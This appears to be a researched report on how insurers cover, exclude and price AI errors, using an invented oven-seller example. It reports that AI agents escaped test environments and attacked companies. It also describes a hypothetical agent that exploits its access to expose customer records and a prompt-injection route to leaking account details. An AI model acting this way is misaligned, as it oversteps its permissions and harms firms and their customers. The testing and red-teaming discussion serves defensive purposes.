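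This leaves the malpractice insurer with little chance of recovering its money from the software company. Browne Jacobson notes that professional indemnity policies commonly exclude losses where the law firm has agreed by contract to limit its right to recover from someone else, and that most AI suppliers' contracts contain such limits. A firm could therefore endanger its cover by accepting a supplier's standard terms, even if it reviews all of the AI's output.

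### Is unchecked AI work a "professional service"?

Suppose the oven seller's lawyer uses AI to write a brief in the fire case and files it without reading it. The judge finds six invented cases in it and throws it out, and the seller settles for $300,000 more than it should have. The seller then sues the lawyer, whose malpractice policy has no AI exclusion.

A lawyer's malpractice policy covers mistakes in professional services. *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, written by the malpractice insurer ALPS for its market, warns that an insurer could argue that a lawyer who blindly relied on the software never provided a professional service. ALPS adds that deliberately accepting the output unchecked might also trigger the exclusion for intentional acts. If courts agreed, human review would become a condition of cover even under policies that don't explicitly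 require it.

Burke expects an insurer to make much the same argument about a lawyer who files six fictitious cases without adequate checking. Crawford (2026) and Lynda Bennett, two lawyers who advise policyholders, also warn of this argument, Crawford in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* and Bennett in an interview for ABA Journal's *Does your professional liability insurance cover AI mistakes?* Chubb tells buyers to check whether an AI error would fall within the definition. None of them cites a claim that an insurer has refused for this reason.

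The law firm LGWM disagrees, arguing in *AI Hallucinations and Legal Malpractice* that failing to verify a citation closely resembles older kinds of malpractice, such as careless research or missing an important case. Most policies cover any negligent act, error or omission in legal services. An insurer's duty to defend usually depends on what the client alleges, so a complaint about negligent use of AI would probably oblige the insurer to pay for a defence. LGWM found no reported appellate decision on the question.

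LGWM has the better argument about the brief. The seller hired a lawyer, who filed a document in court under her own name, and that is hard to call anything but a legal service. If she had filed a junior colleague's work unread, most people would call it malpractice, and the Lloyd's Market Association itself compares reliance on AI with reliance on junior staff. The intentional-act argument has a similar weakness, because the lawyer chose to skip the check but did not intend to cite invented cases.

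ALPS's argument is stronger when no lawyer is involved. Its example is a law firm that offers the public a chatbot or a tool for writing their own legal forms. If the AI makes legal judgements without a lawyer's oversight, an insurer could argue that no lawyer provided a service and that the firm allowed the unauthorised practice of law, which malpractice policies typically exclude. An ordinary malpractice policy might therefore cover a lawyer's poor review of AI work but not legal work the AI does in place of a lawyer.

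A lawyer's conduct after the mistake comes to light may matter more to the insurer than the missed check. LGWM notes that most malpractice policies exclude dishonest acts, so a lawyer who keeps insisting that fake cases are real could lose cover for what began as ordinary negligence. Vaquill AI describes a Colorado case in which the lawyer discovered the problem before the hearing, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern.

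### Architects, medical practices and supervised-use carve-backs

Most of the evidence for carve-backs that depend on human review concerns architects and engineers. WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a press release from the Houston broker Risk Specialty Group, calls a carve-back for supervised use the "most common negotiated outcome" when an insurer proposes an AI exclusion. The carve-back restores coverage for work done with AI tools under human oversight, but the exclusion still applies to autonomous or unsupervised use.

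For the oven manual, this would reverse the result under the standard exclusions. The insurer would pay for the fire if the engineer had read and approved the manual, even though she missed the mistake, but not if the seller had sent it out unread. However, Risk Specialty Group does not name an insurer that has agreed to such a carve-back or quote any wording, and it makes money by negotiating policies. It may be right about its own customers even if the carve-back is uncommon elsewhere.

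Much would depend on the wording, because "human oversight" might mean that a qualified person approved the particular drawing, or only that the firm had someone in charge of AI. American courts often expect the policyholder to prove that an exception to an exclusion (a "carve-back") applies, so the firm would need records of the review. Fenwick warns that restrictive carve-backs are one way insurers can quietly reduce cover.

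Design firms may find it easier than other businesses to produce those records, because a licensed architect or engineer already reviews and stamps important documents. The stamp shows that someone approved the design, but doesn't prove they read it carefully. Risk Specialty Group says most current E&O policies still cover AI-drafted specifications that an engineer has reviewed, revised and sealed, but expects more disputes over designs that received minimal review.

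Reviewing a design is also harder than looking up a citation. Browne Jacobson suggests asking construction firms how they would notice that an AI tool had combined two materials that are safe separately but react with each other. It also gives the example of a tool that neglects emergency exits. The reviewer has to repeat some of the design work to find such mistakes, so an insurer should expect the reviewer's signature to prevent fewer of them than of citation errors.

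There is even less evidence about medical practices. Brokers told Insurance Insider US that they had seen broad AI exclusions on policies for medical facilities as well as architects. They reported no exception for AI output that a doctor has reviewed. If these exclusions resemble Berkley's, a doctor's review would not restore cover.

Some insurers may be using definitions instead of exclusions. Risk Specialty Group warns that a policy can redefine "professional services" to leave out work produced by non-human systems. That would give the insurer in the lawyer's case wording that an ordinary malpractice policy lacks.

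### Written conditions

Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, reports that technology E&O insurers increasingly refuse claims by citing clauses against "unvetted machine-learning decisions". Such clauses would come close to requiring human review, because a firm that vetted its AI's decisions would presumably keep its cover. However, the firm might be able to vet them with software rather than people. Jeziorski, who works for the broker Founder Shield, does not identify an insurer or reproduce a clause.

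*How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* (Andrews) includes observations from Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy and belongs to an association of insurance advisers. He has started to see insurers look for human-in-the-loop requirements when companies use AI to communicate with clients, but he could not confirm that AI governance was a standard or decisive factor in underwriting.

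The Geneva Association found that when insurers extend cyber or E&O policies to generative AI, they typically add conditions or sublimits (lower limits for a particular kind of loss). Bennett's example is a $10 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. A sublimit is much easier to enforce than a review condition because the insurer does not have to know how the firm checks its AI or argue later about whether the check was good enough.

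### Cyber insurers and AI agents

Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI losses within their policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters article from August, draws on interviews with analysts and eight executives at major companies. It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording, but the industry was mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

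QBE's global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said its policies still cover losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover. At-Bay, another cyber insurer, deliberately leaves AI-specific terms out of its policies. Its security chief for customers, Adam Tyra, told Hurley that the customer's loss is what matters for insurance.

Existing cyber wording can also apply to AI without naming it. The Lloyd's Market Association treats AI as a kind of software, which makes it part of the "Computer System" in its model cyber clauses. A policy's cover or exclusion for failures of that system can therefore apply to AI failures too.

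These policies less clearly cover an agent that misuses access it was given. Suppose the oven seller lets an agent into its network to repair security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves into other systems and exposes customer records. No outsider attacked the firm, and the agent may have entered the network without a stolen password or a break-in, so a policy that requires unauthorised access might not pay. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance company Armilla, gave Reuters a similar account of the hard cases.

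Human approval could weaken a claim under a cyber policy. If an employee approved each of an AI agent's steps, the insurer could argue that the firm had authorised them and that there was no security failure. Approval might prevent some losses, but a firm that wants its cyber policy to pay for an agent's mistakes still needs wording that covers mistakes the firm authorised, even if it keeps careful approval records.

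Insurers are discussing exclusions in some areas. Jenny Soubra of Verisk said one concern was that a single model or platform could cause losses at many companies. Another was that an agent could work as designed but make an expensive decision, which some insurers may not consider a cyber event. For example, the oven seller's agent could order too much steel at a terrible price even if its security was sound.

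Jeziorski describes a much harsher market than Reuters does, with insurers quickly adding broad AI exclusions to cyber renewals. He may be seeing customers or insurers that Reuters did not cover. The Reuters account deserves more weight because it names insurers and quotes their underwriters.

It is also unclear which controls cyber insurers will eventually require. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, expects insurers to want a person to approve certain actions, such as sending out sensitive data after an agent has read an outside email. She also expects limits on what each agent can access and records of what it did, which can work without a person approving each action. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that the AI industry is still learning how autonomous models work and which security controls can contain them.

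### Does review lower the premium?

Many people say that good AI governance affects the price of insurance. Francis-Pike and colleagues write that firms with strong controls are likely to get better prices and terms. Burke predicts that within 12 to 18 months, law firms without documented AI protocols will lose access to the most competitive terms. Neither gives a percentage, and governance includes training, data security and written policies as well as human review. A firm might therefore get a better price for its written policies even if its staff approve everything the AI writes.

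No stated discount for a defined human check on AI work is public for E&O, general liability, D&O or cyber insurance, and neither is any comparison of what similar firms pay with and without such a check. American insurers file rating plans with state regulators for many kinds of policy, but no filed plan is known to include a credit for human review of AI or a surcharge for going without it. Some firms may still pay less because underwriters can often adjust a premium within a set range for things like good management. The public would not see a separate AI discount in those cases.

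Insurers may have little to discount for human review yet. In Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers unable to price for genAI exposure*, the UK head of professional indemnity at the insurer RSA said insurers were carrying an unpriced exposure to generative AI. An insurer that adds nothing to the premium for AI mistakes has no AI charge to reduce when a customer prevents them. Underwriters also seem to think most customers' safeguards are already adequate. In the Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey, 89 per cent of professional indemnity responses gave that rating, though the figure comes from at most 19 responses.

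Lawyers' insurance in Australia has a published discount for human review, though it is not specific to AI. The Queensland Law Society's *Professional Indemnity Insurance Renewing & New Practice Questionnaire 2026/27* (2026) offers law firms 15 per cent off their base insurance levy if they review four files for each author every two months. A named person confirms the reviews online, the insurer may check a random sample of firms, and a firm that breaks the terms may have to repay money.

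The discount is worth between A$1,000 and A$40,000. A firm with five authors and a base levy of A$40,000 would save A$6,000 for doing 120 file reviews a year. That is A$50 per review, which probably would not pay for an hour of a solicitor's time. A firm with 100 authors would have to do 2,400 reviews a year and would save at most about A$17 for each. Seeking the discount makes sense mainly for firms that also expect the reviews to prevent mistakes.

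An insurer could copy this design for AI work by specifying how much output people must check and what records they must keep. Choosing how much to check would be harder. Reviewing four files may reveal a lot about one lawyer's habits but very little about an AI agent that sends 1,000 quotes a day. Queensland's insurer is also owned by the law society and covers the state's legal profession, so it can set one rule for everybody. An American insurer that demanded the same work could lose customers to a competitor that asked for less.

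British insurers may have more reason than American ones to adjust premiums for human review. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have begun to state that their policies cover AI, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions. Solicitors in England and Wales must also buy insurance that meets their regulator's minimum terms, which restrict the exclusions an insurer can use. An insurer that has to cover a solicitor's AI mistakes can still ask how the firm catches them and charge accordingly. So far, insurers have asked about this without publishing how the answers affect the premium.

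## What happens to a claim when a required check was skipped?

If a policy requires a check and nobody does it, the insurer can often refuse to pay. Few policies yet require a person to review AI output, but two older requirements give a good idea of how that would work. Many crime and cyber policies require a phone call before a company sends money to a new bank account, and cyber insurers ask companies to state in writing how they protect their logins.

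### The phone call before the payment

Suppose a fraudster emails the oven seller, posing as the factory that makes its ovens, and asks it to pay future invoices into a new account. Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* (2020) covers such fraud only if an employee verified the instruction before paying, through "a pre-arranged callback or other established verification procedure". The firm must also document the check and give the insurer the record when making a claim. Other policies require the call to go to a number the firm already had, since a number in the email might reach the fraudster.

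The clothing retailer The Children's Place lost $967,714 to payment fraud in July 2017. By its own account, a hacker intercepted its emails with a supplier in Thailand, changed the bank details on a form and sent a forged letter explaining the change. The retailer's policy covered such transfers only if it first called the supplier at "a predetermined telephone number". The retailer did not claim to have called, but argued that the condition made the cover worthless, because a firm that successfully checked an instruction would discover the fraud and not pay.

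In *The Childrens Place, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Company* (2019), Judge Salas agreed that this reading would be absurd and held that the retailer only had to attempt to verify the instruction. But the retailer had not alleged that it made an attempt, so she dismissed that part of its case, with permission to amend it. She let a separate claim under the policy's computer fraud cover continue.

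Courts could treat AI review the same way. If a condition required reviewers to catch every mistake, the insurer would have almost nothing left to pay for, so a court would probably ask only whether the firm made a real attempt to catch them.

It is not always clear what counts as an attempt. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes a chief executive who called a supplier to confirm new bank details, left a voicemail, heard nothing before the payment deadline and paid. The insurer won on other wording. The voicemail might satisfy Judge Salas's test, but probably not Intact's clause, because the supplier had not confirmed the details before the payment.

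A second approver doesn't necessarily help either. In *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (2022), one employee of a property settlement firm prepared a transfer and another approved it. The second employee only compared the printed instructions with what her colleague had typed into the software, and both contained the fraudster's account number. The policy required the firm to verify the request under its own procedures, and the trial court found that it had not tried to. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the insurer's refusal for a different reason. The fraudster had posed as a lender, and the policy covered only impersonation of employees, customers, clients and vendors. A person reviewing AI work could make the same mistake as the second employee by checking an AI's answer against a summary the same AI wrote.

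Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe* (2023), written by lawyers who represent policyholders, complains that insurers keep charging for fraud cover while making it much harder to use. The complaint is reasonable, since the firms that lose money are often those whose staff skipped the required verification call. But a call takes little effort and stops many frauds, so an insurer that covered firms that skipped it would have to charge everyone more.

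### When the voice is fake

Deepfakes make people less likely to make a verification call. Andrews recounts how a scammer used deepfake videos of colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to pay out millions. Someone who has just seen the finance director on a video call may think there is nothing left to verify, but the video call would not satisfy a clause requiring a call to a known number. Calling a known number still works fairly well against a cloned voice, because the fraudster would also have to intercept the call.

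A clause that accepts any "established" procedure is weaker. If the oven seller's normal procedure is a video call, a thief using a deepfake could steal the money even though the condition was met, and the insurer would have to pay. The firm could also make the right phone call and still have no cover. Ward and Smith's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* warns that some policies define this kind of fraud too narrowly to include voice deepfakes or manipulated video.

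### Travelers and the missing second login step

Multi-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. In March 2022, the president of International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, signed a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication. Travelers then sold ICS a cyber policy with a $1 million limit, starting on 4 April.

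Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers refused the claim, according to Reed Smith (2022), and on 6 July it asked a federal court to rescind the policy, that is, to treat the policy as if it had never existed. Travelers alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on a server and other systems. Travelers said in its complaint that it would not have issued the policy had it known, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

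Travelers and ICS settled the case on 26 August, about seven weeks after Travelers sued. They agreed in a joint filing that the policy was "null and void, from its inception" (Insurance Journal, 2022), which left ICS without cover for any past, present or future claim. Each side paid its own legal costs. No judge decided whether the statement was false, so the case set no legal precedent.

An insurer would find it harder to disprove a statement about human review than one about whether a server requires the second proof, because a reviewer can read a document carefully, skim it or just click "approve".

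### Three grounds for refusing a claim

The first ground is an untrue answer on the application. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* explains that American insurers can generally rescind a policy over a materially false answer, even if the mistake was unintentional. The answer must matter to the insurer's decision to take the risk, but not necessarily to the claim. If the oven seller gave a false answer about AI review, it could therefore lose cover even for a claim that has nothing to do with AI.

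A firm that fails to meet a condition usually loses only the claim in question, and its policy continues. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that English law distinguishes a condition precedent, which lets the insurer decline the claim, from a mere condition, which only lets it seek damages. The right to seek damages is rarely worth much, and labelling a term a condition precedent does not always make it one.

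An insurer can also rely on a broken warranty. An application answer describes the firm when it applies, but a warranty is a continuing promise, so a firm that warrants that it will review all AI output can break that promise months later. Under the old English rule, a breach ended the insurer's liability even if the firm corrected the problem before the loss. Gurses (2018) calls some of the consequences "draconian". American states have different rules. New York, for example, generally lets an insurer rely on a broken warranty only if the breach materially increased the risk of a covered loss.

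### The British test

Under section 10 of the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, breaking a warranty suspends cover until the firm remedies the breach, whereas under the old rule it ended cover permanently. Section 9 stops insurers from turning a business's answers on its application into warranties, so an insurer that wants the firm to promise ongoing human review of its AI has to write that promise into the policy.

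Section 11 applies to warranties, conditions precedent and exclusions if complying with them would tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss. The insurer cannot rely on a breach if the firm shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". The government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) give the example of a building with the wrong window lock. The insurer can refuse to pay for a burglary through that window but should still pay for a flood.

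It is not enough for the firm to show that the breach did not cause the loss. If nobody read the AI-written oven manual that gave the wrong gap behind the oven, the seller could not win by proving that an engineer would probably have missed the mistake, because an engineer might have caught it. By contrast, Judge Salas asked only whether the retailer had tried to verify the instruction, not whether a phone call would have exposed the fraud.

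Section 11 does not apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a ban on using a vehicle commercially. Gurses considers this distinction central to how the section works. An insurer might argue that a policy for "human-reviewed AI services" defines the whole risk in this way. The UK Parliament also let business insurers opt out of section 11 if the replacement term is clear and they draw it to the customer's attention before the sale.

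Section 11 also does not protect a firm that gave an untrue answer on its application. In that case, the insurer has to show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms had it known the truth. If the insurer would only have charged more, and the untrue answer was not deliberate or reckless, it reduces the payment in proportion. For example, an insurer that charged £5,000 but would have charged £10,000 pays half the claim.

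### Four hundred approvals an hour

Suppose the oven seller also advises restaurants on wiring, and an AI agent drafts the advice. The firm stated in its E&O application that "an employee reviews all AI output before release", and its policy has no AI exclusion. One clerk approves 400 items an hour, which gives her nine seconds for each, enough to read about 35 words. In July, she approves advice to connect an oven to a circuit that cannot carry the load. The restaurant has to close for two weeks and claims $80,000 from the firm.

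If the insurer says that the application was untrue, what matters is how the firm was reviewing items when it applied. If the clerk was approving 40 items an hour when the firm applied in January, and her workload grew later, the answer was probably true. If she was already approving 400 an hour, the insurer would argue that nobody can review wiring advice in nine seconds. The firm would reply that a person saw every item and that the form did not define "review".

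I think the firm would have a reasonable case if nearly all the items were one-line price quotes, but a poor one if they were two-page wiring plans. In Britain, the directors could not simply say they did not know how fast she worked, because under the 2015 Act a firm "ought to know" what a reasonable search of its own information would have revealed, and her approval times were in its logs.

If the policy instead made review of each item a condition precedent, her average speed would matter less than how she reviewed this item. She might have spent four minutes on the wiring advice and two seconds on each of the quotes around it. But if she approved the wiring advice in nine seconds, the insurer could plausibly refuse this one claim on the grounds that she made no real attempt to check it.

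If the firm had given a British insurer a warranty of proper review, cover would have stopped when the clerk's workload made proper review impossible, and resumed if the firm hired enough reviewers in August. But a loss in September from July's advice would still not be covered, because section 10 also excludes losses attributable to something that happened during the breach. The firm could not rely on section 11 for the wiring claim, since a slower reader might have noticed the mistake. It could rely on section 11 if the claim arose from a plan that an engineer had drawn without AI. A British or American insurer could still avoid paying both claims if it managed to cancel the whole policy over the firm's answer on the application.

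### What each side would have to prove

An insurer normally has to prove that an application answer was false. But the policyholder generally has to prove that its loss falls within the cover, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit noted when applying Florida law. Intact's clause includes the verification requirement in the promise to pay, so the firm would probably have to prove that it made the check. A British firm relying on section 11 has to prove that its breach could not have increased the risk.

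A log of approvals is weak evidence on its own. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Court Rejects Coverage for Phishing Loss Under Financial Institutions Bond* (2020) describes how Crown Bank transferred over $2 million after a series of fraudulent emails. The bank's forms indicated that staff had called the customer to verify the requests, but nobody had. The court rejected one of the bank's claims because the bank never held the original signed documents, and asked for more argument on the other claim. Records could be just as unreliable when a clerk presses an approval button 400 times an hour.

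The oven seller would need the exact draft the clerk saw, the times she opened and approved it, and the data sheet she checked it against. Her past corrections and rejections would also help, because they would suggest that she read drafts before approving them. The seller should also keep any email in which it told the insurer about her workload before buying the policy. An insurer that knew she approved 400 items an hour would struggle to argue later that the seller had misled it.

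The insurer would look for the same timestamps, along with staff rotas, speed targets and obvious mistakes the clerk had approved. It might also ask whether she was trained to judge wiring advice. A detailed log could therefore defeat the firm's claim, but deleting it would be worse, especially if the firm has to prove that the review took place.

### Why "human oversight" is a bad promise

The oven seller might take "human oversight" to mean the clerk's approvals, while the insurer expects an electrician to read each item, and neither would discover the difference until a claim arrived. Courts often interpret ambiguous policy wording against the insurer. But the seller might have to sue to get that interpretation, and an $80,000 claim may not justify the cost.

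More detailed wording has its own risks. Miller Nash's *Scam Likely* gives the example of a bank that authenticates a transfer with a username, a password and a phone call, but whose fraud insurance policy requires a security token or a second approver. The bank could follow its own procedure and still have no cover. Buyers also need to know what happens if they miss a check. Chubb suggests asking underwriters whether controls such as call-backs and dual approval will be warranties.

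The oven seller would do better to promise that a qualified electrician will check each wiring recommendation against the manufacturer's data sheet before release and record the result. The policy should also say that a missed check affects only claims arising from that recommendation. The firm would then know what to do, and both sides would know which records to look for. The promise can leave out price quotes. If the firm promised to review "all AI output", it would break that promise as soon as the agent answered an email overnight without review.

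## What do specialist AI policies cover, and what oversight do they ask for?

A firm that cannot have an electrician read everything its AI agent writes could instead buy insurance designed for AI. Specialist insurers mostly assess the system's test results, permissions and logs. Some also ask about human review, but none is publicly known to require a person to approve everything the AI does.

The market for specialist AI policies is young, and the policies vary widely in size. PYMNTS, citing The Information, lists Munich Re, Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker among the companies selling standalone AI liability policies. Limits run from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Deloitte projects that AI insurance premiums worldwide could reach $4.8 billion by 2032, according to *Who covers AI business blunders?*,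 an AFP article in The Star.

Specialist cover takes three main forms. A performance guarantee pays when an AI system misses a measured target. A standalone liability policy covers legal claims over AI errors. An endorsement adds cover for AI errors to a policy the firm already has.

The same mistake can trigger one of these types of coverage and not another. Suppose a software company supplies the oven seller with an AI system that reads repair requests and picks the replacement part. In three months it handles 2,000 requests and gets one wrong, which leaves a restaurant without an oven for its busiest week. The restaurant claims $30,000. A performance guarantee would pay nothing, because one error in 2,000 would beat almost any target. A standalone policy would probably pay if the oven seller is legally responsible. An endorsement to the seller's E&O policy might pay only if picking parts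 counts as a professional service.

### Guarantees that a model will perform

Munich Re, a German company that insures businesses and other insurers, has sold performance cover for AI under the name aiSure since 2018. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say it mainly covers model drift, in which a model loses accuracy without warning because the real world has changed from the data it learned from. The parts system would drift if the factory launched a new range of ovens and the AI kept choosing parts for the old one.

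Munich Re's head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, told AFP that no technical method can fully prevent errors, because AI systems are statistical models. A performance guarantee therefore sets a tolerable error rate and pays out if the system exceeds it.

Suppose the software company promises the oven seller 97 per cent accuracy over three months, and an insurer backs the promise. The contract pays $40,000 for each full percentage point below the target, up to $200,000. At the end of the period, technicians take 2,000 repair requests at random and compare the AI's choice with the part that actually fixed the oven. The AI chose correctly in 1,900 cases, or 95 per cent. The payout is then:

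(97 − 95) × $40,000 = $80,000

Under these invented terms, the oven seller needs only the measurement to be paid. It doesn't have to show that anyone was negligent or that a customer sued. A real contract might pay only for losses the seller can prove.

The two sides therefore have to agree on how to measure accuracy. In a test of 2,000 requests, a system that is 97 per cent accurate would almost never score as low as 95 per cent. In a test of 100 requests, it would score 95 per cent or lower about 18 per cent of the time, and the insurer would have to pay even though the system had not got worse. A system that had become much worse could also pass a small test by chance.

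A human check can also change whether a guarantee pays. If a clerk catches half of the 100 wrong parts before they ship, customers receive the right part in 1,950 cases, or 97.5 per cent. The guarantee still pays $80,000 if it is based on the AI's own choices, but nothing if it is based on the parts shipped. In the second case, the insurer would want to know whether the clerk will still be checking parts next quarter.

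An insurer can estimate the price of a guarantee from tests, even without a long record of claims. Suppose repeated tests suggest a 15 per cent chance that the system falls one point short and a 5 per cent chance that it falls two points short. The expected loss is:

(0.15 × $40,000) + (0.05 × $80,000) = $10,000

Trout and colleagues recommend this approach for AI insurance generally, with test scores serving as "quasi-actuarial data". The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the tests match the AI's work. If the new range of ovens arrives in the second month, the insurer will have tested the AI only on the old range.

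### Liability cover for AI errors

Armilla launched its liability cover in April 2025, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market, including Chaucer. According to Leung and colleagues, Armilla emphasises hallucinations (false output that an AI presents as fact) and AI liability more broadly in its public materials.

Phil Dawson, Armilla's head of AI policy and partnerships, told AFP about a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but needed a special policy. Ordinary liability insurance usually covers a firm for its employees' mistakes without anyone testing the employees first, but Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities before agreeing to cover it.

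Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman's fund NFDG. AIUC says that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses and that "the world's most trusted insurers" back them, but Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* does not name any. The insurer's identity matters to buyers because that company has to pay the claims.

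AIUC planned to sell insurance to AI companies so that those companies could protect their business customers. One of them, ElevenLabs, makes AI voice agents and says its agents can now be insured "just like any other employee". Unlike most employees, though, the agents must go through thousands of tests before AIUC issues the certificate that the cover depends on.

If the oven seller used an insured voice agent that misquoted a price, it would not necessarily recover its loss. Liability insurance normally pays what the policyholder legally owes. If the seller lost $80,000 but its contract limited the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $24,000, the supplier's insurer would owe at most $24,000, even under a $50 million policy. The seller would need its own cover for the rest.

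Testudo is newer to the market. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told S&P Global in February 2026 that the company was keen to be in the market early and start underwriting. Its count of AI lawsuits gives it some evidence of how often companies are sued, but little evidence of the average cost of a claim.

### AI cover added to ordinary policies

An endorsement can restore some of the cover that AI exclusions remove, or prevent disputes over silent cover. Zhu describes endorsements that name particular AI risks, such as hallucinations, biased decisions and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). One example is the generative AI endorsement that AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, offers for its cyber policies.

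The rest of the policy usually still applies. If a cyber policy pays only after a security failure, adding AI coverage to it may help when a hacker manipulates the oven seller's agent but not when the agent gets a price wrong.

Counterpart, which writes policies for small businesses on behalf of several insurers, extended its AI cover to all its professional liability products in November 2025. The policies cover errors from a customer's own AI tools and from those supplied by other companies. This is useful to firms that buy their AI, since the ISO exclusions can apply regardless of whose AI made the mistake. Counterpart's examples include claims against a consultant whose report contained hallucinations and a financial adviser whose AI-assisted projections were wrong.

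The broker Founder Shield adds cover for AI malfunctions and hallucinations to professional policies. For an extra charge, the policy can also cover losses from an AI that orders too much stock, according to The Star. The oven seller would need a similar extension for an agent that bought too much steel, because the firm itself loses money and there may be nobody to sue it.

Vouch and HSB, a Munich Re company, also offer AI cover. HSB's is aimed at small firms. In the public materials that Leung and colleagues examined, Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC emphasise intellectual property and technology errors, while Coalition emphasises deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks. A business could therefore have "AI insurance" but no cover for the AI mistake it is most likely to make.

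| Product | What triggers payment | Launched | Insurer behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | AI performs below an agreed level | 2018 | Munich Re | Leung and colleagues |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors | April 2025 | Lloyd's insurers | Leung and colleagues |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents, up to $50 million | July 2025 | Not named at launch | Coverager |
| Counterpart | AI errors in professional work | Expanded November 2025 | Aspen, Markel, Westfield Specialty and others | Counterpart |

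### What underwriters examine

AIUC ran 5,835 technical tests on ElevenLabs's agents in 14 risk categories, imitating real AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection. These tests provide far more evidence than an application form, but many mistakes are still possible.

Suppose the oven seller's agent passed 5,835 similar tests without a failure. Its true failure rate on such tests would very probably be below about 1 in 1,900, but at that rate an agent that sends 1,000 quotes a day could still fail about every other day. If the tests were spread evenly across categories, each category would have about 417. A perfect score in one category would only make a failure rate above roughly 1 in 140 unlikely there. Ordinary emails should be easier than tests designed to make the agent fail, so its everyday record might be much better. The tests don't measure how much a failure would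 cost.

The cost depends partly on what the firm lets the agent do. A model that poses a modest risk as a drafting tool can pose a serious one when connected to a payment system. Zhu wants underwriters to ask what human approvals the AI needs before acting, and also what authority the firm has given it, what controls govern it, and which systems it can change.

Limiting an agent's permissions can sometimes protect a firm better than a human check. Leung and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", the software developer Simon Willison's name for a system that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send information out. The oven seller's email agent has all three features. A stranger could use prompt injection to obtain another restaurant's account details, and a clerk approving hundreds of replies might not notice. If the firm removed the agent's access to other customers'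 accounts, the attack would fail even without a clerk's review. Leung and colleagues conclude that such systems need controls before insurers cover them.

When underwriting a policy, Counterpart assesses the company more than the model. It uses more than 2,000 data points to assess governance, compliance and responsible use of AI, according to Business Insurance's *Counterpart offering expanded AI coverage*. Running thousands of tests on every tool a small consultancy uses would probably cost more than the consultancy's premium. Human review could easily be among the data points, but Counterpart has not published how much any single answer changes the price.

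Trout and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. They want insurers to ask about governance and staff knowledge of AI, run or require red-teaming (attacks by testers looking for weaknesses), and base prices partly on a system's safeguards. Where appropriate, they would add chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. They also note that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If both surveys are roughly right, many underwriters overestimate their customers' controls.

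A firm with good controls may still not get cover for accumulation risk. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not readily price this risk. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream AI providers for now. Such an exclusion would need careful wording. The oven seller would keep most of its protection if the exclusion applied only to a provider's outage, but the policy could be nearly worthless if it applied to any wrong answer from the provider's model.

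### Human review in AIUC-1

AIUC's technical standard, AIUC-1, is the clearest public evidence of what a specialist AI insurer looks for. The January 2026 version has 49 requirements, from protecting customers' data to preventing catastrophic misuse, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*.

For a firm to earn the AIUC-1 certificate, an accredited auditor has to review its agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent has to be tested with thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to do these audits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, says certification involves red-teaming every quarter and a review of operational, legal and technical controls every year.

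C007 is the requirement that deals most directly with human review. It calls for a system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to look at, but it is optional in the April 2026 copy of the standard at myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*. A firm that adopts C007 has to define "high-risk" and build software that detects such outputs. A documented process for people to review the flagged outputs is only "supplemental" evidence, so a firm could apparently show the core evidence for C007 without showing who does the review.

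Flagging can still make a reviewer much more useful. Suppose software flags the 30 oddest of the oven seller's 1,000 daily quotes, and those 30 include four of the five wrong ones. A clerk who reads them carefully can catch most of the day's mistakes in well under an hour. A random 30 would contain a wrong quote only about one day in seven. But C007 describes an alert, which may not hold a quote back until the clerk approves it.

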